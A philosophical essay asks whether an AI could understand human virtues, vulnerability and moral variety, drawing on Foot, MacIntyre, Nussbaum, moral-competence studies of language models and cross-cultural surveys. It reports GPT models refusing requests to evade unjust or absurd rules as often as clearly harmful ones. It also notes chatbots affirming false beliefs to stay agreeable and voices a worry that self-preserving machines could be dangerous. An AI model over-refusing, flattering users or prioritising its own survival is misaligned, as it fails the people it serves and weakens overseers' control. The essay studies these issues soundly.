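When Collins answers a new question well, we can be fairly sure he has understood something, because no human could memorise enough answers to do so without understanding. A language model's training data may already include the question and what several philosophers wrote about it. Julia Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence in their roadmap for testing models (*Nature*, 2026). A model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

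Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new questions that can't have been in their training data, and writing several versions of each question, changing both details that should alter the verdict and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Models' answers can also change with things that don't matter. In one case Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

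Most researchers haven't tested for competence in this sense. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. All but one had models give verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers. Thirty-three also had models justify their verdicts, but none checked whether a model's justification had actually led to its verdict. Nearly all the papers also used short descriptions in which researchers had already picked out what mattered morally. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model.

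Later, more demanding tests have given mostly encouraging results. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had models and people write moral analyses of twelve cases. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that judges who didn't know the source rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the people's, but that the models did worse when the researchers buried the cases in irrelevant detail. In a newer set of 1,000 cases, irrelevant detail barely changed which features the models identified as morally relevant. Lazar thinks this problem is basically solved for short written cases, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

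A model can list the right features and still not base its verdict on them. Lazar's group tested this by asking models for help getting around rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. In control cases, refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, so their correct refusals in the control cases apparently didn't depend on what made those cases different. xAI's Grok was willing to help with many requests of both kinds, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better. Lazar attributes the failures to how companies train their models rather than to a lack of ability.

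His group also wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one below it. One might run from saving one life to saving a million. The researchers made models choose between each statement and 30 others, 20 times per pair. A model that responds to the number of lives should choose a statement more often the higher it is on the ladder. A model that had learned only to predict text scored 10% for coherence, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. Yet when the researchers asked about the order of the statements, models got it right about 97% of the time. They could evidently identify a stronger reason and still not give it more weight when choosing.

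May doesn't think current models are morally competent. Lazar thinks they are, at least at analysing single cases, but he distinguishes this from acting on the analysis. Their views are closer than they sound, since Lazar also says that models can easily justify either side of a question. A good justification is therefore weak evidence of why the model reached its verdict. The best evidence comes from changing a reason and seeing whether the verdict changes.

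Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no behaviour could show that a model takes part in a human "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a practice in which words get their meaning from what people do with them. Fenoglio holds that when a person talks to a model, only the person can take on commitments, answer for them and enforce standards of correctness. A more capable model would be in the same position, because greater ability would not give it standing among speakers. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it that standing.

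Much of this could be true without limiting what a model can know. Williams's observer has no standing in the valley either. If she accused a man there of leaving his dead unavenged, nobody would accept it from her, but she may understand the accusation perfectly well. Fenoglio could reply that the observer still answers to other anthropologists for her claims, whereas a model answers to nobody. That difference affects whom we can blame for a mistake, but it is much less clear why it should prevent a claim from being knowledge.

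### The talking lion

Wittgenstein thought that someone could master a people's language and still not understand them. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he gives the example of arriving in a country with strange traditions. He then remarks that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him".

Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a talking lion is hard to believe if taken literally. Zoologists already understand much about lions that can't talk, and a lion that could describe its hunts would presumably help them. Wittgenstein may have meant that we learn what words mean from their place in a life, and that a lion's life is so unlike ours that we wouldn't know how it was using its words. We might not be able to tell its jokes from its threats. Elsewhere in the *Philosophical Investigations*, he wrote that the behaviour humans have in common is what lets us interpret an unknown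 language.

An AI that studies humans is in roughly the lion's position, except that it has learned our language and is trying to understand us. The anthropologists had a large advantage over it because they were human. Winch himself thought that any conception of human life involves certain "limiting notions", which Lukes lists as birth, death and sexual relations. Evans-Pritchard had never consulted an oracle before he met the Azande, but he knew what it was to fall ill and to wonder whose fault it was. Geertz, who relied on fellow-feeling less than the others did, still called normal capacities for it essential, if only so that people would tolerate him. When he explains *lek* to readers who have never been to Bali, he compares it to stage fright because he expects them to know what that is like.

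The success of anthropologists is good evidence that people can understand a human way of life without living it, but much weaker evidence that something could understand it without living any human life. Collins discusses an intermediate case, Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently and had learned most of what she knew from people who read to her. Collins concludes that a person needs very little of the usual human body to learn a language, even though the language developed among people with ordinary bodies. This is encouraging for a learner that has only text. But Madeleine still lived a human life, in which she had been hungry and tired and other people had always looked after her.

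Being human can mislead an anthropologist too. Geertz warns that what people call empathy usually means fitting others' experience into our own idea of a person. Someone who relied on it in Java might have thought that the smiling widower was heartless, or in shock. A language model has no grief of its own to compare with his, so it can't misjudge him that way. But it could still misjudge him by relying on descriptions of widowers in the books it was trained on, if most of those books came from places where a grieving man is expected to weep.

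## Can a being that cannot be hurt understand courage or care?

The widower in Java had lost the person at the centre of his life. A language model has no spouse, so nothing like that can happen to it. Aristotle thought the gods were at least as safe from misfortune, and that it made no sense to credit them with most of the virtues. In the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks what just or brave acts a god could perform. He says it would be absurd for gods to make contracts and return deposits. They have nobody to be generous to, and it would be strange for them to have money. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, because they have no bad appetites. He concludes that they spend their time in contemplation.

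Aristotle argues that humans need virtues such as courage and justice because of their "composite nature", which includes a body and passions as well as reason. A just person needs other people to treat justly, whereas a philosopher can contemplate alone. On this view, gods have no use for courage or justice. They might still understand both, as someone who never gambles can understand a bet. To show that they couldn't, we would need to know more about how the virtues depend on human weakness and need.

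### Virtues as correctives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot proposed in "Virtues and Vices" (1978), long before *Natural Goodness*, that a virtue has to correct some bad or dangerous tendency that people generally have. Courage corrects for fear, and temperance for appetite. Justice and charity correct for most people's tendency to care less about others' rights and well-being than about their own. Which traits are virtues therefore depends on "what human nature is like". Foot thought the traditional list might need revising, because it may emphasise sensual impulses too much and neglect others, such as the desire to feel put upon.

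A being with no fears or appetites would have nothing for virtue to correct. Mark Twain wrote in 1894 that it is no compliment to call a creature brave unless it is "part coward", and *Temptation and Easy Virtue* quotes this along with several similar remarks. Foot also thought that courage requires mastering fear, so on her account a robot that entered a burning house without fear would not be brave.

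But someone who doesn't need a corrective can still understand it. An optician with perfect eyesight knows what glasses are for and can tell which pair will help a customer. Mastering fear is also only part of courage. Foot denied that a fearless murderer acts courageously, because courage serves good ends. To recognise courage, an observer has to judge whether a goal was worth risking a life for, and experiencing fear doesn't teach anyone how to judge this.

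### Learning independence from other people

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that moral philosophers had paid far too little attention to illness, injury and old age. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he complained that they mentioned sick and disabled people mainly as people whom others might help, and presented the helpers "as though they were continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre's Philosophy of Mercy's Clandestine Work in a Secular World*). He didn't want readers to think of disabled people as a separate group, because everyone has been a helpless infant and most people who live long enough will need help again.

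We also depend on others to become independent reasoners and to remain so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he held that small children simply follow their desires. Parents have to teach them that what they want now may not be what is best for them. Adults can still deceive themselves, so they need friends who will ask them to explain conduct that looks short-sighted or out of character. To answer, they have to work out what they were trying to do and put it in a way that makes sense to someone else.

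MacIntyre concluded that people need two sets of virtues, one for reasoning independently and one for acknowledging how much they depend on others. Bernacchio (2018) lists beneficence, just generosity and *misericordia*, or mercy, among the virtues of acknowledged dependence. Just generosity means giving people what they need without calculating the return. It is a matter of justice as well as kindness because those who have received care owe care to others, though often not to the people who looked after them. Mercy responds to urgent need, even a stranger's. The Church Life Journal writer remembers how neighbours, strangers until then, rushed to help after a boating accident.

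*Flourishing in the Rarámuri-Pogótuame* finds the virtue of just generosity in *kórima*, a practice of the Rarámuri people of northern Mexico. A Jesuit missionary explains that translating the word as "alms" is a mistake. Someone who shares food knows that he will later be in need himself, and that when he is out in the hills, Rarámuri other than those he fed will not let him die.

In *Dependent Rational Animals*, extracts of which appear on For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre claims that people can acquire and exercise these virtues "only insofar as we participate in social relationships of giving and receiving". An invulnerable being could give, but it is hard to see what it would need to receive. MacIntyre also warns that people can use such relationships to dominate those who depend on them, so understanding dependence requires understanding this danger.

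### Goods that can be lost

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) that some of the best things in human life depend on luck. Friendship, love and political activity all involve other people, who may die or betray us. In Euripides' play *Hecuba*, a captive queen learns that a trusted friend has murdered her son for gold. She and her women blind him and kill his children. Nussbaum takes the play to show that misfortune can damage even a good character, because a good person has to trust others, who may betray that trust.

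In her essay "Transcending Humanity", Nussbaum discusses Odysseus's decision to turn down the immortal and ageless life the goddess Calypso offers him and go home to Penelope, who will grow old. She thinks we can understand his choice because much of what we admire in people makes sense only within human limits. A god who can cross the world in a moment can't run a great race, and a being that can't die can't risk its life for a friend. She still thinks people can reasonably fight disease and fear death without wanting to become another kind of being.

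### An argument about what is at stake

These philosophers explain why an invulnerable being would lack certain virtues. An argument that it couldn't even understand them might go like this:

1. To understand courage, temperance, gratitude or care for the dying, one has to understand what is at stake for the people involved.
2. Only a being that can lose something itself can understand what is at stake for others.
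3. An invulnerable being cannot lose anything.

It would follow that an invulnerable being cannot understand these virtues.

The first premise is plausible for courage. A woman who goes back into a burning house is brave if she does it for a neighbour's baby and foolish if she does it for her phone, and nobody could tell the difference without knowing what a baby's life is worth. The premise is plausible for gratitude too, since lending someone a coat is a much bigger favour in January, especially if the lender has only one.

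Care for the dying requires a more difficult judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot argued in "Euthanasia" (1977) that life can still be good for someone who is suffering, but that mere survival is not a good. A life needs a minimum of basic goods, such as the support of a family or community, more or less enough to eat, and being able to lie down to rest at night. She also thought that, other things being equal, death would not be good for a man who wants to die because he is afraid of becoming a burden. A nurse whose patient asks to die therefore has to find out why he is asking and what he still has to live for.

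Temperance fits the argument less well. A heavy drinker may lose his job and his marriage, and he can usually tell you so himself. Understanding why he drinks anyway is harder, and having had a strong craving probably helps. But having a craving is different from being able to lose something, so an immortal who craved wine might understand him better than a mortal who had never craved it.

### Do we have to be able to lose something?

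The second premise is more doubtful. One reason to accept it is that feelings seem to show people what matters. Olsson (2022), in *Natural Goodness and the Affective Ground of Judgment*, argues that Foot was so determined to reject the view that moral judgments express emotions that she left feelings no role in them. Olsson thinks moral knowledge depends on feelings that respond to a person's situation. Aristotle similarly thought that people who live by passion have no conception of what is noble and truly pleasant, because "they have never tasted it".

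If Olsson is right, a being without feelings would be missing something important. But the premise is about being able to lose something, and a being can do that without having feelings, as an oak does when it loses a branch.

People also judge well about losses they have never suffered. A midwife without children can know what a stillbirth means to the parents, and an oncologist needn't have had cancer to know what it means to patients. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) describes an Afghan widow who begged for poison for herself and her five children when officials came to close her bakery. She wanted to spare them "a slow death from starving and shame". Readers who have never gone hungry can understand why she feared starvation, though some will need the shame explained.

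Suffering a loss also doesn't guarantee good judgment about it. Aristotle noticed that some people seem to be their own best doctors but could not help anyone else. He also thought that people don't become doctors by reading textbooks, and that written treatments are useless to people without experience. But doctors get that experience by treating patients rather than by being ill themselves. An AI that had only read about dying patients would lack this experience, but it might gain some by working alongside nurses and finding out which of its suggestions helped.

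Gratitude is another example. Aristotle admired the great-souled man, who, MacIntyre complained, is happy to forget what he has received. This man is mortal and was once a helpless infant, yet he does not understand gratitude well.

A defender of the second premise could reply that the midwife and the oncologist have lost other things, and that both will die. The premise requires only that they can lose something. No human being could be a counterexample, since even someone born unable to feel pain can break a leg or lose her mother. Human cases still make the premise less convincing, because they show how much people can learn by listening. A young nurse may have lost only a grandmother, but after a few years on the ward she may understand very well how a man of ninety feels about leaving his wife. Similarly, colour-blind people learn to talk convincingly about colours by living among people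 who see them.

If understanding care required being vulnerable, we would expect an invulnerable being to make mistakes that vulnerable people don't make. It might try to reduce a dying man's pain as far as possible, not seeing that he would rather be in some pain and awake when his daughter arrives. But a nurse could point this out, and the being could learn to ask patients what they want. If it then judged new cases as well as good nurses do, it might well still not know what the man's fear is like, but it is not obvious that it would know less than they do about what he needs.

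The man might still prefer a nurse who will also die one day. An invulnerable being could understand *kórima* from the missionary's explanation, but it could not practise it. If it gave a hungry man food, it would be giving alms, because it will never be hungry in the hills itself. So MacIntyre may be right that people can't acquire or exercise these virtues without giving and receiving, even if an outsider can know what the virtues are.

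The third premise is true by definition if "invulnerable" means unable to lose anything, but a being that cannot die may still have a lot to lose. In the *Iliad*, the immortal goddess Thetis mourns her mortal son Achilles while he is still alive. She can lose him because she loves him. Anyone who cares about something outside her control is vulnerable in this way, which is why Nussbaum counts love among the fragile goods. The argument therefore applies to Aristotle's gods, who only contemplate, but not to every being that is safe from injury and death.

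### Can an AI lose anything?

A company can switch an AI off, delete it or retrain it. Switching it off is not much like death if the company keeps a copy and can start it again later. Deleting every copy is more like death, but it is a loss for the AI only if things can go well or badly for it. Otherwise it is a loss only for the people who used it.

Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose an AI that helps look after hospital patients is in some sense concerned about them, and the hospital retrains it to care only about freeing up beds. The patients are worse off, but the AI may have no regrets. If a woman lost her kindness after a brain injury, we would think this a misfortune for her even if she didn't mind. We would think so because she has a good of her own, which today's language models probably lack.

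Even if deletion were a loss for an AI, it would be unlike most human losses. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws on the bioethicist Florencia Luna's view that people are vulnerable only with respect to something, in relation to someone and under certain conditions. An AI that was vulnerable to deletion might gain a general idea of having something to lose, which is all the second premise requires. It would still have to learn from people what it is like to be hungry or bereaved.

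Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose machines that would have more at stake. Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep conditions inside their bodies, such as temperature, within the range they need to survive. Man and Damasio think that feelings are how organisms with minds experience the state of life in their bodies. A machine that had to regulate itself in a similar way to survive might therefore develop an equivalent of feelings and come to care about what it does.

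Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a very simple version of the idea in software. Their neural network had to recognise handwritten digits. It could also "ingest" a digit, which changed its learning rate, or how much it adjusts itself after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals the network simulated itself with and without the change a digit would cause, tested both versions on recent images, and ingested the digit if the change improved accuracy.

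The researchers made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that a 0 might count as a "nine". With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the training data, or about one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

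Man and colleagues describe their network as vulnerable because misclassifying a digit can lead it to make a bad decision about itself. But in their published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. A network that mistakes a 9 for a 0 therefore gets exactly the change it has just tested. By contrast, someone who mistakes a poisonous berry for a safe one is harmed by the berry's real properties. The network may have done well simply because it could raise its learning rate when the labels kept changing. The researchers did not compare it with standard methods that also adjust the learning rate, such as Adam.

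One worry is that machines built to preserve themselves could be dangerous. The 2019 proposal includes one answer, which is to give such machines further feelings so that they could understand other beings' self-interest and have empathy. The digit experiment doesn't test this, since the network had no other being to understand. The example of Aristotle's great-souled man also suggests that having needs of one's own is not enough. A machine that had to protect itself might be a worse carer if looking after a patient put it at risk.

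### Judging without fear

Having a personal stake can distort people's judgment. Courts don't let judges decide cases in which they have a financial interest. A doctor who is afraid of death may put off telling a patient that she is dying, and a son who expects to inherit may agree too quickly that his mother has suffered enough. In the valley where families avenge their dead, people who refuse to take revenge look weak and may invite attack, so everyone has a motive to believe that revenge is right. An observer with no family to protect could think about the cousin's innocence without that pressure.

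Aristotle says we should not think only of human things but should, so far as we can, "make ourselves immortal". He is recommending contemplation, although the passage could be mistaken for advice to settle disputes with such detachment. He adds that even a contemplative person lives among other people, and so chooses to act virtuously.

Fear can also be informative. A mountain guide who feels uneasy on a slope may have noticed something about the snow that he can't put into words. A fearless guide would need another way of noticing it. If he had one, such as an instrument that measured the snow reliably, he might judge the slope better than a frightened guide.

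An AI without fear could still be biased. Xu and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes affirm false beliefs to remain agreeable. They also describe what other philosophers call pathogenic vulnerability, which is vulnerability caused or worsened by attempts to help. For example, a chatbot meant to relieve loneliness may replace the friends who would have relieved it. Each of its replies can be warm and sensible, so the harm shows only over many conversations.

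A chatbot that has learned to please people could fail a dying woman in the same way as the frightened doctor, by letting her believe she has plenty of time. It could do better without fearing death, but it would need to understand why it matters that she has perhaps a month left and a sister she hasn't spoken to for years.

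## Is there one human life form to describe?

Foot's theory judges people by how humans live, but almost everything humans do varies from place to place, which is a problem for the theory. A naturalist can write "the wolf hunts in packs", but humans marry one person or several, own land privately or in common, and punish theft with anything from a fine to an amputation. Care for the dying varies too. In some places, a doctor shows a dying woman respect by telling her that she has a month left, while in others her relatives expect to hear the news first and decide how much she should know. An observer describing how humans care for the dying would have to include both customs.

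Congdon (2023), in *Changing Our Nature*, quotes a well-known version of the objection from Bernard Williams, who compared Aristotle's list of virtues with any we might draw up now and concluded that pictures of a good human life differ in spirit as well as in detail. Williams thought there were "many and various forms of human excellence" that don't fit together, so any moral outlook specialises in some human possibilities and neglects others. A warrior who would die for his reputation and a monk who has renounced his may both be admirable, but nobody can live both lives. Williams doubted that further inquiry would show that human nature demands one kind of life.

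Chrisoula Andreou has argued that even an animal species can have several sound ways of living. Some male bluegill sunfish, for example, grow large, build nests and guard the eggs. Others mature early, stay small and dart into another male's nest to fertilise eggs there. A small male with no nest is not defective, because his whole development suits him to a different way of breeding. If humans were like this, most people might live by cooperating while a few lived by cheating, and the cheats would be no more defective than the small sunfish.

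Thompson could describe each type of sunfish separately, as he could with lions and lionesses. But human cheats don't look much like a separate type. The small sunfish never builds a nest, whereas most people who cheat strangers keep some promises to their friends and are indignant when someone cheats them. Andreou's point is more convincing about temperament. A group may do best with some bold members and some cautious ones, in which case neither kind has anything wrong with them.

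### The same questions everywhere

Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, replied to the objection from variety by looking at how Aristotle drew up his list of virtues. He started with parts of life that nobody can avoid, such as facing death, having bodily appetites, sharing out scarce things and being insulted, rather than with traits his neighbours admired. He then asked what it is to choose well in each. On the "thin" definition, courage is whatever disposition makes someone respond well to the danger of death. People may give rival "thick" definitions, which specify what that disposition is.

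Nussbaum compares disagreements about virtue with disagreements about thunder. People used the word "thunder" for a noise in the clouds long before they knew its cause, so someone who thought Zeus made the noise and someone with a good scientific explanation disagreed about the same thing. Aristotle's great-souled man thinks himself worthy of great things, while many Christians have admired humility. On Nussbaum's view, these ideals are likewise rival answers to the same question, how people should regard their own worth.

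If they are rival answers, some may be wrong. Aristotle mentions a law in the Greek city of Cyme that made a man guilty of murder if enough of his accuser's relatives testified against him. He called such customs stupid, and thought that people in general seek what is good and not merely what their ancestors did.

A shared question needn't have a single answer, however. Everyone who tries to explain thunder hears the same thing, but people who ask what courage requires share only the danger, and it doesn't follow that one response to it is right for all of them. Nussbaum accepts this, and expects that debate would eliminate many answers and might leave a small number of acceptable ones. People can also put the same answer into practice differently. Friends in England and in ancient Athens had different customs about visiting, but in both places they could enjoy each other's company and wish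 each other well.

This would help an outside observer a lot, because it could treat a blood feud and a criminal court as two answers to the question of what to do about a murder. Eliminating the bad answers is harder. The law in Cyme fails at its own purpose, since relatives who saw nothing can't know who committed the murder. But killing the murderer's cousin may well deter murder in the valley, so the observer needs some other reason to reject it.

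Nussbaum thought the most serious threat to her view was a different objection, that people may not even share the experiences that are supposed to raise the questions. She cites Michel Foucault's work on the ancient Greeks, who treated sexual desire as an appetite like hunger and thirst. They worried about self-mastery and cared much less than modern Westerners do about whether the partner was a man or a woman. So a modern argument about homosexuality doesn't simply continue a Greek one. The Stoics went further and claimed that babies learn to regard pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. The Stoic claim is hard to believe, but the Greek example is a good one. An observer who classified both the Greek and modern debates as "sexual morality" would have missed what each side was worried about.

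Karl Marx inspired a third objection, that some virtues are only remedies for bad arrangements. Aristotle argued that abolishing private property would leave people with nothing to be generous with. A Marxist would answer that a society with no need for that kind of generosity might be better off. Humans need enough to eat, but an observer who saw generous people doing good everywhere could easily conclude that they need private generosity.

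### Learning a language, learning a practice

Thompson's comparison of a life form with a language suggests another way to allow for variety. Growing up speaking a language is part of human life, but growing up speaking Finnish is not. A child who never learns any language lacks something humans need, while a child who learns Finnish but no Hindi does not. Perhaps humans similarly need some arrangement for bringing up children and some rules about who may use what, and each society supplies the details.

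In *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson also gave social practices a separate place in his theory. He treated a practice such as promising as something general that many individual actions express, much as one wolf's hunting expresses how wolves live. An observer could then describe humans at two levels, as animals that live by practices and as people who live by particular practices.

The comparison with the linguist's two dialects breaks down when someone thinks a practice is mistaken, as the man who spares the cousin does. Hähnel notes that philosophers influenced by Hegel have looked for norms in a social or political form of life as well as in the species. But if the practice were the only source of norms, the man's neighbours would be right by definition.

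### A life form with a history

Congdon thinks Williams's objection relies on a hidden assumption, that moral standards can be objective only if they never change. This idea is at least as old as Sophocles' Antigone, who defends burying her brother by appealing to laws that "live forever". But an oak needs deep roots whether or not oaks have always had them. Foot herself wrote that judgments about a species hold for it "at a given historical time". Humans with other powers might not need promises, but humans as they are now need them regardless of what anyone wishes.

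Some of Foot's defenders want something more permanent. Hacker-Wright looks for it in upbringing, since nobody can raise a child to act for reasons without patience and some courage and temperance. Congdon answers that our idea of a decent upbringing comes from our own upbringing, which has a history. This seems to show less than he wants, because a need can last as long as there are human beings without being eternal. People in the valley may disagree with us about nearly everything to do with honour, but they still have to care for their babies at night.

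The most original part of Congdon's article concerns what happens when people put their needs into words. Following Charles Taylor, he notes that describing a table as having four legs doesn't change the table. But if a woman has vaguely warm feelings about a colleague and then realises that they are tinged with jealousy, putting it that way may change the feelings she is trying to describe. Taylor calls this articulation. She can still get it wrong, since she may be jealous and fail to see it.

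Congdon thinks some facts about humans do not depend on the words people have for them. Microbes, for example, helped people digest food long before anyone had a word for the microbiome. But he thinks friendship and humiliation depend partly on what people feel, which depends partly on the words they have. His main example is the long struggle to name wrongs against women, with terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape". Michele Moody-Adams thinks such movements teach nothing fundamentally new about morality, because people already had the concept of justice and had failed to apply it. Robert Pippin finds it implausible that a moral fact lay hidden for thousands of years until someone noticed it. Congdon takes a position between them, holding that the reasons for condemning these wrongs were there all along, but that the new words also helped create new ways for men and women to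 live well together.

It is less clear how to tell a good articulation from a bad one. Suppose the valley's songs have taught men to feel an unavenged death as a disgrace. A man who spares the cousin may then suffer real humiliation, partly because of the songs. Congdon says that articulations must be faithful to what people need to survive and flourish, but the songs have changed some of what people there need. He could reply that the cousin wants to live and the cousin's children need him, and that neither depends much on songs. He would seem right to appeal to these needs, but that doesn't tell us how to weigh them against the man's disgrace.

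Articulation also creates a difficulty for the outside observer that a wolf naturalist doesn't have, because people can read what is said about them and change in response. Suppose an AI tells millions of people that good friends set clear limits on what they ask of each other. Some readers may start to resent requests they used to welcome. A few years later the AI could find this resentment and count it as evidence that it had been right. To check, it would need to look at letters written before its advice, or at people who never read it, and ask whether those who followed the advice had become lonelier.

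Congdon thinks nobody can fully understand from a neutral standpoint what humiliation or closeness to loved ones means. If so, an AI might be badly placed to find the right words for such experiences, but it could still suggest some. A friend who has never been jealous can ask a woman, "Are you sure you're not jealous?" and let her decide whether the word fits. This works well as long as she can say no. If the AI is very persuasive, or has told everyone she knows the same thing, her agreement is much weaker evidence that the word fits.

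### Sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) examined moral variety more systematically than philosophers, who often argue from a few striking cases. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed things fairly and respecting property.

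They tested this on a large archive of ethnographies, which are accounts of societies written mostly by anthropologists who have lived in them. They used 60 societies from six regions. For each, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

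That score is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and found fairness in only nine societies. But they found more values in societies that ethnographers had written more about, so many of the missing values probably just went unrecorded. If some society had despised courage or thought it wrong to help one's children, the researchers would have had a good chance of finding it.

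However, the categories are very broad. Under the coding rules, avenging a dead relative counts as helping one's family, and both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises count as reciprocity. The valley would therefore support the theory, and so would a neighbouring valley where people forgave their brothers' killers. "Respecting property" covers societies with very different views about who can own what, including whether slavery is acceptable.

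Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value or which value took priority in a conflict, but their impression was that societies differed a lot in this. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others keeping the group together mattered more. In a comment printed with the study, the philosopher David Wong mentions a disagreement within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family and disapproved of theft. Wong doubts that such conflicts always have a single correct resolution.

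Other commentators thought the seven values left things out. Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and about how to treat the dead, which are hard to explain as cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Both believed in fairness, but the one who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares.

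Other large studies find a common pattern with different emphases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The overall pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust and moral concern for people in general were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Enke offers tentative evidence that trade caused some of this difference. If it did, the finding would fit Congdon's view quite well, since people who depend on strangers have more need of virtues that extend to strangers.

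These studies make it hard to believe that each culture invents its morality from nothing, and they support Nussbaum's claim that people everywhere face many of the same questions. They don't show that the common answers are correct. Natural-historical judgments aren't statistical claims, so all 60 societies could approve of something that humans don't need, and one society that admired cowardice would not show that humans can do without courage.

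### Software that reads ethnographies

An outside observer that learns about human morality from text already exists in a crude form. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry 2024) extended the earlier study to 256 societies by having a computer count words. The researchers listed words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and expanded the lists with a database of related words. Given "member", the database returned many words for the penis, which the researchers had to remove by hand. The program then searched 9,653 paragraphs on ethics, about 1.6 million words.

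The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value. The software's "bravery" list also included generosity, so that row isn't a direct comparison.

| | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, estimated by software | All 256, estimated by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
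| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

Alfano and colleagues report that the software agreed with the human readers about 80% of the time. Agreement this high is easy to reach because most paragraphs don't express any given value. Human readers found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 94% of the time. The software found 110 of those 138 paragraphs but also selected 469 others, so about four in five of its selections were wrong.

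The researchers recognise that their method exaggerates how widespread the values are. They argue that it probably does so by about the same amount in the new societies as in the original 60, since the moral words were about as common in both, and that the values are therefore about equally widespread. This is a reasonable inference about what a reading of the texts would show, but the software could not interpret them.

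It also gives the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad." When the researchers read some of the paragraphs, they found cases that the counts had hidden. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that the Pashtun admired young men for daring thefts. The researchers think these cases show values competing with each other, not a society that rejects one of them. This may be true of the thefts. It is a less natural reading of the !Kung, although people who don't value fighting could still admire other kinds of courage.

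A current language model could avoid many of these mistakes, because it takes account of the words around "brave" or "steal". Its results would still depend on what it was asked to look for and on who wrote the texts. The archive is mostly in English and consists mostly of outsiders' descriptions of other people's morals. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* warns that researchers who begin with a theory tend to find the patterns it predicts and to miss moral ideas that belong to a particular culture. One alternative is to derive the categories from the texts, as *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* tries to do with lists of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment.

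### Whose values do language models pick up?

Language models learn from far more text than this archive contains, but some peoples have written much more of that text than others. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, questions from international surveys of values and compared their answers with those of representative samples of people from many countries. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the models' answers moved closer to that country's for 71–81% of the countries and territories.

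Later work suggests caution about such results. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the culture a model seemed to resemble could change with the format of the questions. A model that resembled a country on some issues didn't reliably resemble it on others, and instructions to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects. So it may be wrong to think of a model as having one culture's values, as a person brought up in Sweden might.

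In an observer of human life, this unreliability may be worse than a steady bias, because people could correct for a model that they knew always answered as a Swede would. If its answers depend on how someone phrases the question, one family might hear that a dying woman needs to be told the truth by her doctor, and another that a dying woman's children should decide what she is told, with each answer presented as what human beings need. It would be better to ask each woman how much she wants to know.

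## What can measurements of human flourishing contribute?

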